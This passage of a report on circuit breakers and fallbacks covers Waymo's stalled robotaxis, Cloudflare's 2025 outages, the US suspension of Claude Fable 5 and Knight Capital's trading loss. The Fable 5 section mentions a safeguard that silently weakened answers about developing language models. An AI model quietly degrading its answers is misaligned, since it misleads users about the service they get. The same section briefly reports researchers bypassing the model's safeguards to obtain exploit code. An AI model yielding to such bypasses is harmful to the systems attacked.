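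Accounts of the cause also differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. The cause affects the remedy, because hiring more staff would not help a car that cannot reach them. Such a car has to be able to pull over by itself. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have done so.

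### How the queue grows

Requests from cars can quickly overwhelm the staff who answer them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day the cars send ten a minute, and each gets an answer almost immediately.

In a power cut the cars send 100 requests a minute. The backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A car that asks at that point waits 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes. More generally, while the surge lasts:

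wait = time since the surge began × (requests per minute ÷ answers per minute − 1)

If requests then fall back to ten a minute, the staff need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. The formula eventually overstates the backlog, which cannot exceed the number of cars because a waiting car sends no new requests. But 600 waiting cars would already be more than half of Waymo's San Francisco fleet.

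To keep up, the company in this example would need 50 people instead of 20, or cars that request help only 40% as often. Waymo's real staffing was also thin for an emergency that affected many cars at once. KQED reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or about one for every 43. That can be enough when cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many of them reach dark traffic lights at once.

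A company whose cars hand over to people when unsure must therefore base the threshold for asking on how many requests its staff can answer when an emergency affects many cars at once. Uber had also overestimated what people could do, by relying on one driver to notice a hazard without a warning and act within about a second.

A long waiting time could trip a circuit breaker for the whole fleet. If the company in the example stopped accepting new passengers once the wait passed two minutes, the breaker would trip after 80 seconds, with 80 requests in the queue. Cars already on the road would still need a place to park that they could reach without sending a request, or they would keep adding to the backlog.

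Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., nearly five hours after the power cut began. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that at 4 p.m. the company was still telling journalists that its cars were serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. He sent five such texts in three hours. Waymo itself decided to pause, and the mayor seems to have learned of the decision only later in the evening.

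### When standing still causes harm

Arizona's rules for driverless cars, which the NTSB quotes, give "bringing the vehicle to a complete stop" as an example of a reasonably safe state after a failure. Stopping is sensible for one faulty car on a quiet street, but in San Francisco some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

The SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, found that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency workers did so in at least two of them. The stalled cars were unlikely to hit anyone, but stopping was still unsafe because they kept help from people elsewhere in the city.

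Stalled cars also trapped one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that freeing one robotaxi may require moving another first. So answering requests in the order they arrive could leave a road blocked even as the queue gets shorter.

A car parked at the kerb would have been much safer than one stopped in a traffic lane. When Waymo paused the service, it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

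### What Waymo and regulators did next

Waymo now sends its cars an alert when a whole region has lost power. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that are out. This reduces requests when staff are busiest, but it also removes a human check, so the change is only as safe as the cars' decisions at intersections where many drivers are confused. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but they may have been the easier ones, since cars requested remote help when their software was uncertain.

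At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and introduced a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices directly, but the company did not commit to this at the hearing.

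Emergency workers had struggled to reach Waymo. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED. A California law from 2024, AB 1777, required companies to provide, by 1 July 2026, a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. A company that uses the same staff to answer this line and requests from cars could meet the limit on most days but miss it in the next power cut.

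California's two robotaxi regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission, said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also drafting rules for remote drivers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff.

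Teaching cars to handle power cuts does not prepare them for other emergencies. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency workers.

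Waymo's cars held up traffic again in November 2026, during flooding. With more storms expected the following week, the company paused its entire San Francisco service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). The pause left passengers without the service indefinitely, but it kept the cars from getting stuck on flooded streets.

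## Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and storing copies of pages close to the people who read them. About 20% of the world's websites use it, including ChatGPT's, so a fault at Cloudflare can block other companies' websites. In November and December 2025, it had two outages that began in safeguards in its own software, a limit on memory and a switch for disabling faulty rules.

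### The file that was too long

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score every request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can block requests according to that score. The model uses about 60 traits of each request, called features. Cloudflare lists these in a feature file, which it rebuilds every five minutes and sends to all its servers so that the model can keep up with new bots.

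*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by Cloudflare's chief executive (Prince, 2025), explains how this file brought the network down. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the file, so that one user's bad query would be less likely to affect others. The change also made a second set of tables visible. The query that builds the feature file did not specify which set to use, so it returned entries from both and filled the file with duplicates.

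To save time, Cloudflare's software reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software detected the error, but its programmers had not written code to handle it, so the software crashed and visitors got an error page. The number of features must have more than tripled from the usual 60 to pass the limit, although Prince writes that the file doubled in size.

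### Why engineers suspected an attack

At first the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare was changing the permissions on its database one part at a time, and the query that produced the file ran every five minutes. The file was bad only when the query ran on a part with the new permissions, so the network went down with a bad file and recovered with the next good one. Once every part had the new permissions, all the files were bad and the errors became constant. *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage* (Hicks, 2025), an analysis for the monitoring company ThousandEyes, instead attributes the fluctuation to servers loading new files at different times. Prince's explanation fits better with the whole network recovering at once.

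Internal errors rarely come and go like this, and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks. Its status page, which runs on another company's servers, also went down. This was a coincidence, but it made some engineers think that someone was attacking both. Engineers also spent the first hour and a half on Workers KV, the storage service where the first symptoms had appeared.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
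|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Visitors start to see errors (Prince also gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route Workers KV and a login service around the new software, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop producing new files and successfully test an old one |
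| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally again |

The automated test took three minutes to detect the fault, and people needed another two hours to find its source. During the recovery, customers who had been waiting to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard all tried at once, and their retries added to the load, slowing the dashboard again from about 14:40 to 15:30. Half-open breakers are meant to prevent this kind of overload during recovery.

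### The effect on AI services

ChatGPT's website, OpenAI's developer website and the website for its video generator, Sora, returned errors from about 11:30 to 14:40 UTC. According to OpenAI (2025), its mobile apps and the service through which other companies' software calls its models were unaffected. Someone using ChatGPT in a browser could therefore have lost access while the insurer's letter-summarising software kept working and its circuit breaker rightly stayed closed.

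The Independent's *ChatGPT down* (2025) reports that visitors to ChatGPT saw the message "Please unblock challenges.cloudflare.com to proceed". That address belongs to Cloudflare's check for telling people from bots, which was now blocking people. FOSS Force, a technology news site, reports that many people also could not reach Claude or the AI search service Perplexity for several hours. Anyone who used Claude's website as a fallback for ChatGPT's might have found both down, because the two companies shared a supplier.

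### Separating the limit from the response

The memory limit was reasonable. It prevented a faulty file from using up a server's memory, and at 200 features it was more than three times the usual number. The harm came from letting a file that exceeded the limit stop all the traffic that depended on the bot model.

Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), describes two places where the company's software could have contained the fault. The part that read the file could have switched to checked default values. If that failed and the bot model's software crashed, the main software could have let traffic through with an acceptable default score. A circuit breaker that counted these crashes would fit in the main software.

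| Response to a bad file | Effect on websites | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last good file | They stay up, and the model still scores visitors | The model misses new kinds of bots |
| Skip scoring (fail open) | They stay up without bot scores | Bots that the model would have caught get in |
| Block traffic (fail closed) | They go down | Everyone is kept out |

Continuing to use the last good file would have been the best response to this fault. Engineers ended the outage by installing an old file by hand, which the software could have done automatically at the start. By 14:24 the last good file would have been about three hours old and the model would have missed about 35 updates, but it should still have detected most of the bots it had caught that morning.

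This fallback needs an alert, or servers might run on the same old file for weeks without anyone noticing. It also needs a good test of which files to accept. A file with 150 features, 90 of them duplicates, would stay under a limit of 200 and replace the last good one. Cloudflare could also reject any file with, say, 20% more features than the one before. This would sometimes reject a legitimate update, but that would do little harm because the old file would still work.

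During the outage, some customers sent visitors directly to their own servers, which removed Cloudflare's protection. Aaron Turner of IANS Research estimated that several well-known sites bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours (Krebs on Security, 2025). Attackers could see the change in public internet records and try sites that Cloudflare had shielded. Turner was helping one company work out which of the many new entries in its logs were real attacks, but he did not report a confirmed break-in. Skipping only the bot score would have been less risky, because Cloudflare's other filters would have kept working.

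Many customers could not bypass Cloudflare because they could not reach the controls for doing so in its dashboard. The dashboard's login page used the same human check that had failed, so anyone not already logged in was shut out.

Failing closed was the right choice for another Cloudflare product, Access, which checks who may enter a company's internal systems, because failing open would have risked letting strangers in. During the outage most new logins failed, but nobody whose login failed reached those systems, and people who had already logged in could carry on. A newspaper might accept some extra bots to stay online, whereas a bank might prefer to close its login page for an hour.

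### Visitors with a score of zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one. The newer version crashed on the long file. The older one kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, which websites with rules against bots treated as a sign of a bot. According to Prince, these sites would have blocked large numbers of real people, while sites that did not use the score were not affected.

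The older software continued to pass traffic, so it appeared to fail open, but its default score made some websites fail closed. It also reported no errors, so a breaker that counted errors would not have tripped. A separate value for "not scored" would have avoided the confusion and let each website owner decide whether to admit unscored visitors.

### The switch that failed on 5 December

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall checks what visitors send to a site, and engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each request it could hold in memory, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size, and nobody needed it at the time, so the engineers turned it off.

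To do so, they used a kill switch that disables individual rules. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but the software then looked for the results of the rules it had not run, found nothing and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for years.

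The outage lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. These customers were on the older traffic software and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. The newer software, which had crashed in November, handled the change without an error. Claude's website was also down that morning. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025), a status notice first posted at 09:02, attributes the repair to an unnamed "upstream provider", and the timing fits Cloudflare's outage.

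A stop is software, so engineers need to test it on every kind of component it may have to stop. They also need to test whatever normally uses that component's results. In the earlier credit-scoring example, the bank should press the stop button while the system is halfway through some applications, then check that none disappear and that no letters go out. The engineering blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) praises kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new kinds of failure.

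The engineers also had time to be careful, because the testing tool was not harming customers, but the kill switch took effect on every server within seconds. If Cloudflare had tried it on 1% of servers first, the bug would have affected only about 0.28% of traffic, assuming the vulnerable websites were spread evenly. A real emergency may leave no time for a gradual rollout, which makes testing the switch beforehand more important.

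Surfing Complexity warns against reading too much into two outages so close together. If 12 plane crashes happen at random over a year, the chance that each month has exactly one is about 0.005%, so clusters are normal. But in both outages, Cloudflare sent a change to its entire network at once, which would have been a weakness even if the outages had been years apart.

### What Cloudflare has repaired

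After the November outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as data from customers. He also promised more kill switches, a review of how each part of the traffic software fails, and a way to keep error reports from overloading the servers, which had slowed the network during the outage. In December the company added gradual releases for configuration changes and better emergency access for its staff, and set itself a deadline of the end of March 2026. It believed the changes planned after November would have helped prevent the December outage, but they were not ready in time.

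One of the repairs caused another outage on 20 February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that engineers were automating the removal of customers' internet addresses, which staff had previously done by hand. The new program was supposed to request only the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion. Because the request was missing a value, the program received all the blocks and began deleting them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then, about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline. Cloudflare restored the last ones at 23:03 UTC, more than four hours later.

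Tuber and Trumic then promised a circuit breaker that would stop changes when they happened too fast or affected too much of the network. The program took an average of 22 blocks offline each minute, so a breaker set to trip at 50 blocks would have done so in less than two and a half minutes.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announces that the repair programme is complete. Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, and software reverses them automatically if it detects a problem. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps the last good one. If there is no good file, the response depends on the product. Bot scoring, for example, fails open. Cloudflare has also created backup access to 18 important internal services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. A new rule forbids the programming shortcut behind the November crash. The announcement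 does not mention the circuit breaker for mass deletions.

These are the company's own claims, and the record so far is too short to prove them. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), a review of the year's major outages up to mid-November, lists only the February outage for Cloudflare. But Prince had called the November 2025 outage the company's worst since 2019, so several quiet months would not have been unusual even without the repairs. On 26 November 2026, some customers again had trouble reaching the dashboard, according to Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday*, an Albanian news report. Cloudflare introduced a fix 36 minutes after it began to investigate, and said websites and their protection had kept working throughout.

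## When the supplier withdraws the model: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Cloudflare's engineers could repair its faults themselves, usually within hours. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5, a model that was working normally, and customers went without it for more than two weeks. A circuit breaker could detect that the model was unavailable, but the customer still needed an adequate replacement.

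### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, the company received a US government order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would switch off both models for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did so because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

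Customers had almost no time to prepare. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, though neither of the company's posts mentions a deadline and one says the order took effect immediately. By 9:59 p.m., almost 4 a.m. on Saturday in Frankfurt, calls to Fable 5 were returning a 404 "not found" error, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

Customers who used the model through another company also lost access. Amazon's cloud business confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many suppliers' models, told its users that it did not know "if or when" access would return, according to the notice quoted in devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

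The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic's tests are not neutral evidence, because it wanted the order lifted, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

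On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. The company now sells a successor, *Claude Fable 5.2*, directly and through three large cloud providers.

### A stop without a published threshold

The order was in effect a kill switch. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence. He relied on a law that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence.

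This was a new use of both powers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, points out that the department had advised companies since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power. However, Mayer Brown says the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern. According to the Harvard Law Review, it remains unsettled whether a model's reply to a person abroad is an export.

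Customers could not predict how long the stop would last. Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement "until further notice" (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Four members of Congress asked him on 18 June what criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The kill-switch bill before Congress would at least list the incidents that justify a shutdown.

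### The effect on customers

The best-documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and whose developers are in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). According to the complaint, Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to its platform (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion also said that the order had sidelined its engineers and that it could not regain the competitive ground it was losing (Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026)).

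These are one party's claims, and some are hard to accept in full. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so Legion cannot have relied on it for long. Opus 4.8 was still available, and Legion's competitors had lost Fable 5 as well. If Anthropic had withdrawn a model that customers had used for a year, the harm would probably have been much greater.

Anthropic offered partial refunds to customers who had upgraded after 9 June and cancelled before 20 June, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*. A subscription refund does not cover the cost of moving software to another model, so customers bore most of it.

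### What the customer's breaker can do

Suppose the insurer had used Fable 5 to summarise its letters. From Friday night, every call to Fable 5 returned a 404 error. Portkey's default setting ignores this code, so the breaker would never have tripped, and every summary would have failed until somebody noticed. A breaker that counts 404 errors would have tripped within a few calls and sent the letters to the fallback.

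A program may also receive the code 404 if an engineer misspells the model's name. A breaker should stop the calls in both cases, but only a person can find out whether to correct the name or prepare for weeks without the model. The breaker therefore has to alert someone when it trips on this code.

An ordinary restart rule also works badly here. With a 30-second cooldown, the breaker would have sent more than 50,000 test calls during the suspension. These would have used few resources, since each failed at once. But on 1 July a test would have succeeded and the breaker would have automatically returned all the letters to Fable 5, although the model's safeguards had changed. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless requests for help with code. Opus 4.8 answers those instead,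 and a customer's breaker would count its answers as successes.

### Preparing a fallback that can last for weeks

The insurer can hold its letters in a queue during a 20-minute outage, but during an 18-day suspension the fallback becomes its normal service, so it has to have most of the fallback ready beforehand.

To keep its second model tested, the insurer has to repeat the grading whenever either supplier releases a new version. It also has to check the second account's quota. If it handles 1,000 letters an hour at 3,000 tokens each, it needs 50,000 tokens a minute. A quota of 20,000 tokens a minute would cover only 400 letters an hour. The insurer can find such problems early by sending 2% of its letters to the second model every day.

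Engineers usually refine a prompt until one model follows it well, but another model may respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose the insurer's software requires the policy number alone on the first line, but the fallback model writes "Policy number:" in front of it. The software then rejects every summary, and a breaker that counts rejected answers trips on the fallback as well. The check should accept a valid policy number anywhere in the answer, and the insurer should keep a tested prompt for each model.

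Twelve working days fell between the order and the return of Fable 5. At 1,000 letters an hour for eight hours a day, the insurer would receive 96,000 letters in that time. Handling them all by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 80 extra staff. But if only 5% are urgent, such as those about a hospital stay or a missed payment, five people could handle them while the rest wait. The insurer therefore needs a simple way to pick out urgent letters without the model, for example by the department they are addressed to.

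Software can make the first switch within seconds, but an authorised person then has to decide whether the second model is good enough for weeks of use and which tasks to suspend. Because the June order arrived late on a Friday night in Europe, the insurer would have needed a named person on call and a deputy. The contract and data protection terms with the second supplier also have to be in place before the switch, since the letters contain medical details.

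**A rule for switching back.** After a withdrawal, the breaker should stay open until a named person closes it. The insurer could first send 5% of its letters to the returned model, compare its summaries with the fallback's for a few days, and then move the rest. A gradual return would have been useful in July, when some users complained that Fable 5 performed worse than before, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. News reports are a poor reason to switch back, because they can be wrong about whether the model has returned. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) had to correct its claim that it had done so around 18 June.

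### Two suppliers that fail together

Even a small overlap in the causes of two suppliers' outages makes the second supplier much less useful. If two suppliers are each available 99.5% of the time, each is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the year, or about 13 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's downtime has a cause that also stops the other. If u is the share of time each supplier is down and s is the part of that downtime they share:

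time both are down ≈ s × u + ((1 − s) × u)²

With u = 0.005 and s = 0.1, shared outages take up 0.05% of the year, or about 4.4 hours. Chance overlaps between the remaining outages add 11 minutes. Both suppliers are therefore down at the same time for over four and a half hours a year, about 20 times as long as if their outages were independent.

A third supplier exposed to the same shared causes would remove almost all of those 11 minutes but none of the 4.4 hours. Halving the shared part to 5% would save more than two hours. The insurer therefore gains more from choosing a second supplier that has little in common with the first than from adding a third.

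Averages like these also leave out rare, long withdrawals. Eighteen days is 432 hours, about as much downtime as a supplier with 99.5% availability would have in ten years.

Different suppliers may depend on the same cloud or network company, or be subject to the same government. An outage at the network company Cloudflare in November 2025 cut people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. In the same month as the Fable 5 order, the US government asked OpenAI to offer its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A customer who planned to replace one company's newest model with the other's could have found both unavailable.

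The table compares three fallbacks for an insurer that uses an American supplier's newest model. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run.

| What the insurer loses | Older model, same supplier | Second American supplier | Open-weight model on its own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model only | Works | Works | Works |
| The supplier's whole service | Fails | Works | Works |
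| A cloud on which both suppliers depend | Fails | Fails | Works |
| All American suppliers, by government order | Fails | Fails | Probably works |
| Its own gateway | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In June 2026 the simplest fallback, an older model from the same supplier, would have been enough. It would not have been enough for everyone in February, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use any of the company's products, so a defence contractor with Opus 4.8 as its fallback would have lost both models.

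### Models hidden inside other products

Many companies use AI models without a contract with the model supplier. The insurer, for example, may buy a claims system that calls Fable 5 from a software company. If its staff use that system as the manual fallback for letters, withdrawing Fable 5 disables both the usual way of producing letters and the fallback. People at the insurer may not have known that both depended on the same model.

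After the order, lawyers advised customers to search for everything that calls the model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists internal tools, agents, routing rules, fallbacks and aliases, which are names such as "latest" that point to the newest model. An alias could have moved a company onto Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone deciding to use it, and the company would have lost the model three days later.

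The insurer has to ask the seller of each product it buys which model and version the product uses, which cloud hosts it and what happens when the model is unavailable. If the seller silently switches to a weaker model, the product keeps running, but the insurer's earlier accuracy tests no longer apply. Model suppliers can also weaken answers without telling users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, one safeguard did this deliberately for requests about developing advanced language models. AI Central reports that the company apologised within two days and promised to make every such fallback visible.

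### What European law asks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to plan for the loss of a supplier. DORA covers digital services in general, and a model that a bank reaches over the internet would normally count as one. The bank remains responsible for meeting its legal duties, whatever its suppliers do.

Article 28 requires an exit plan for services that support a critical or important function. The bank has to document and test the plan, identify alternatives, and be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business. Deciding on loans is probably an important function, though summarising routine letters may not be. The bank must also keep a register of all its contracts for digital services, which supervisors can ask to see. If banks' registers list only the seller of a claims system and not the company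 that supplies its model, they would not help a supervisor discover that 50 banks depend on the same model.

Article 29 requires the bank to assess concentration before signing a contract for an important function. It has to consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on the same company, or closely connected ones, for other services. It must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as a second supplier, but doesn't have to adopt any of them. It also has to consider the risks of long subcontracting chains.

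Article 30 requires the contracts to include service levels, help during incidents, and rights to end the contract with a minimum notice period. For important functions, the supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect the service, allow audits, and keep providing the service for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. But in June 2026, no contract could have made Anthropic continue against a government order. An exit plan that assumes a six-month transition fails if the supplier has to stop the same evening, so the bank also needs an emergency plan that works without any help from the supplier.

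Article 25 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component for it, such as a model, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. In the earlier credit-scoring example, this agreement would be between the software company and its model supplier, and the bank would not be a party to it. The article does not require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing the model, so the software company has to negotiate that separately.

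Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies the system. The bank might therefore become the provider if it replaced the model inside the credit-scoring system during an emergency. The software company can reduce this risk by including the fallback model in its original assessment of the system, so that a switch is a planned change.

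### What to settle in the contract

A buyer's contract should distinguish between three kinds of notice. A supplier can announce the retirement of an old model months ahead. For an outage, the buyer needs a message within minutes, at an address that somebody monitors at night. When a government orders a withdrawal, the supplier may have no time to warn anyone, but it can still promise to tell customers as soon as it knows and to return an error code used only for withdrawals. Customers could then set their breakers to switch immediately when they receive that code, and to stay open.

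The logs should record which model and version answered each request, and whether a safeguard blocked the request or passed it to another model. The buyer should store this information itself, because it may lose access to the supplier's records along with the service. It also needs to know what data the supplier keeps. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This requirement matters to an insurer whose letters describe illnesses.

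Several companies may be able to stop the same system. In the credit-scoring example, the model supplier can withdraw the model, the software company can switch off its product, and the bank can stop using it. The contracts should state who may take each step, for what reasons, and whom they must tell. For example, if the model supplier suspects that one agent is misusing the model, it should block that agent's credentials before suspending the bank's whole account. The bank should be able to stop an agent at any hour without first opening a support request with the seller. The bank should also agree on who pays while a service is suspended.

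### Whether a second supplier is worth the cost

A second supplier costs money every year, even if the customer never needs it. Suppose the insurer spends €60,000 a year on testing, legal work and engineering to keep one ready, and loses its first supplier for 18 days once every ten years. Summarising 96,000 letters by hand would take 8,000 hours and cost €240,000 at €30 an hour, an average of €24,000 a year. Shorter outages add little, because the letters can wait. On these invented figures, the second supplier is not worth its cost. Keeping an older model from the same supplier tested, for perhaps €5,000 a year, is better value, though it protects only against the loss of a single model.

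The bank would receive 21,600 loan applications in 18 days, at 50 an hour. If a tenth of those applicants went elsewhere, at €500 in lost profit each, the bank would lose €1.08 million, or an average of €108,000 a year. It could afford to pay considerably more than the insurer for a second supplier, and it may have to, because a fallback for a high-risk system needs much more testing.

The second supplier also increases the risk of data theft. If each supplier has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, using both nearly doubles the chance that customers' data leaks. The bank can limit this risk by removing names from the applications it uses for routine tests and sending real ones only after a switch. But then it may not discover a problem with real applications until the night it needs the fallback.

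## Stock market halts and the proposal to extend them to AI trading

US stock markets introduced a circuit breaker in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and most other major markets have since adopted them, according to Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Markets therefore provide a long record of how people behave when they know an automatic stop is near. Trading firms also need their own stops. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nothing automatically stopped its faulty trading software.

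### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this program traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes to fill 212 small orders.

In late July, Knight installed new code on the program's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that count to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. When the 212 orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg ran without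 its stopping rule and averaged about 19,000 trades per order.

Knight had several warnings and limits, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Warning or limit | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| 97 automatic emails before the market opened, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| A price limit 9.5% above or below the market price | It did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the opening |
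| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders |
| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It gave no alarm, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| An automatic shutdown after a set loss | It covered only some strategies of one trading group |

By the end, Knight had a $3.5 billion position in shares it had bought and a $3.15 billion position in shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions grew steadily, their combined size increased by about $2.5 million a second. A breaker connected to the $2 million limit would have tripped within the first second. A $50 million limit would have caused far fewer false trips, and the breaker would still have tripped after about 20 seconds. Any reasonable limit would have prevented most of the loss if it had been able to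 block orders.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which source was responsible. Engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. It lost an average of $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the system before investigating would have been much cheaper.

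In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have.

### What the rules require of trading firms

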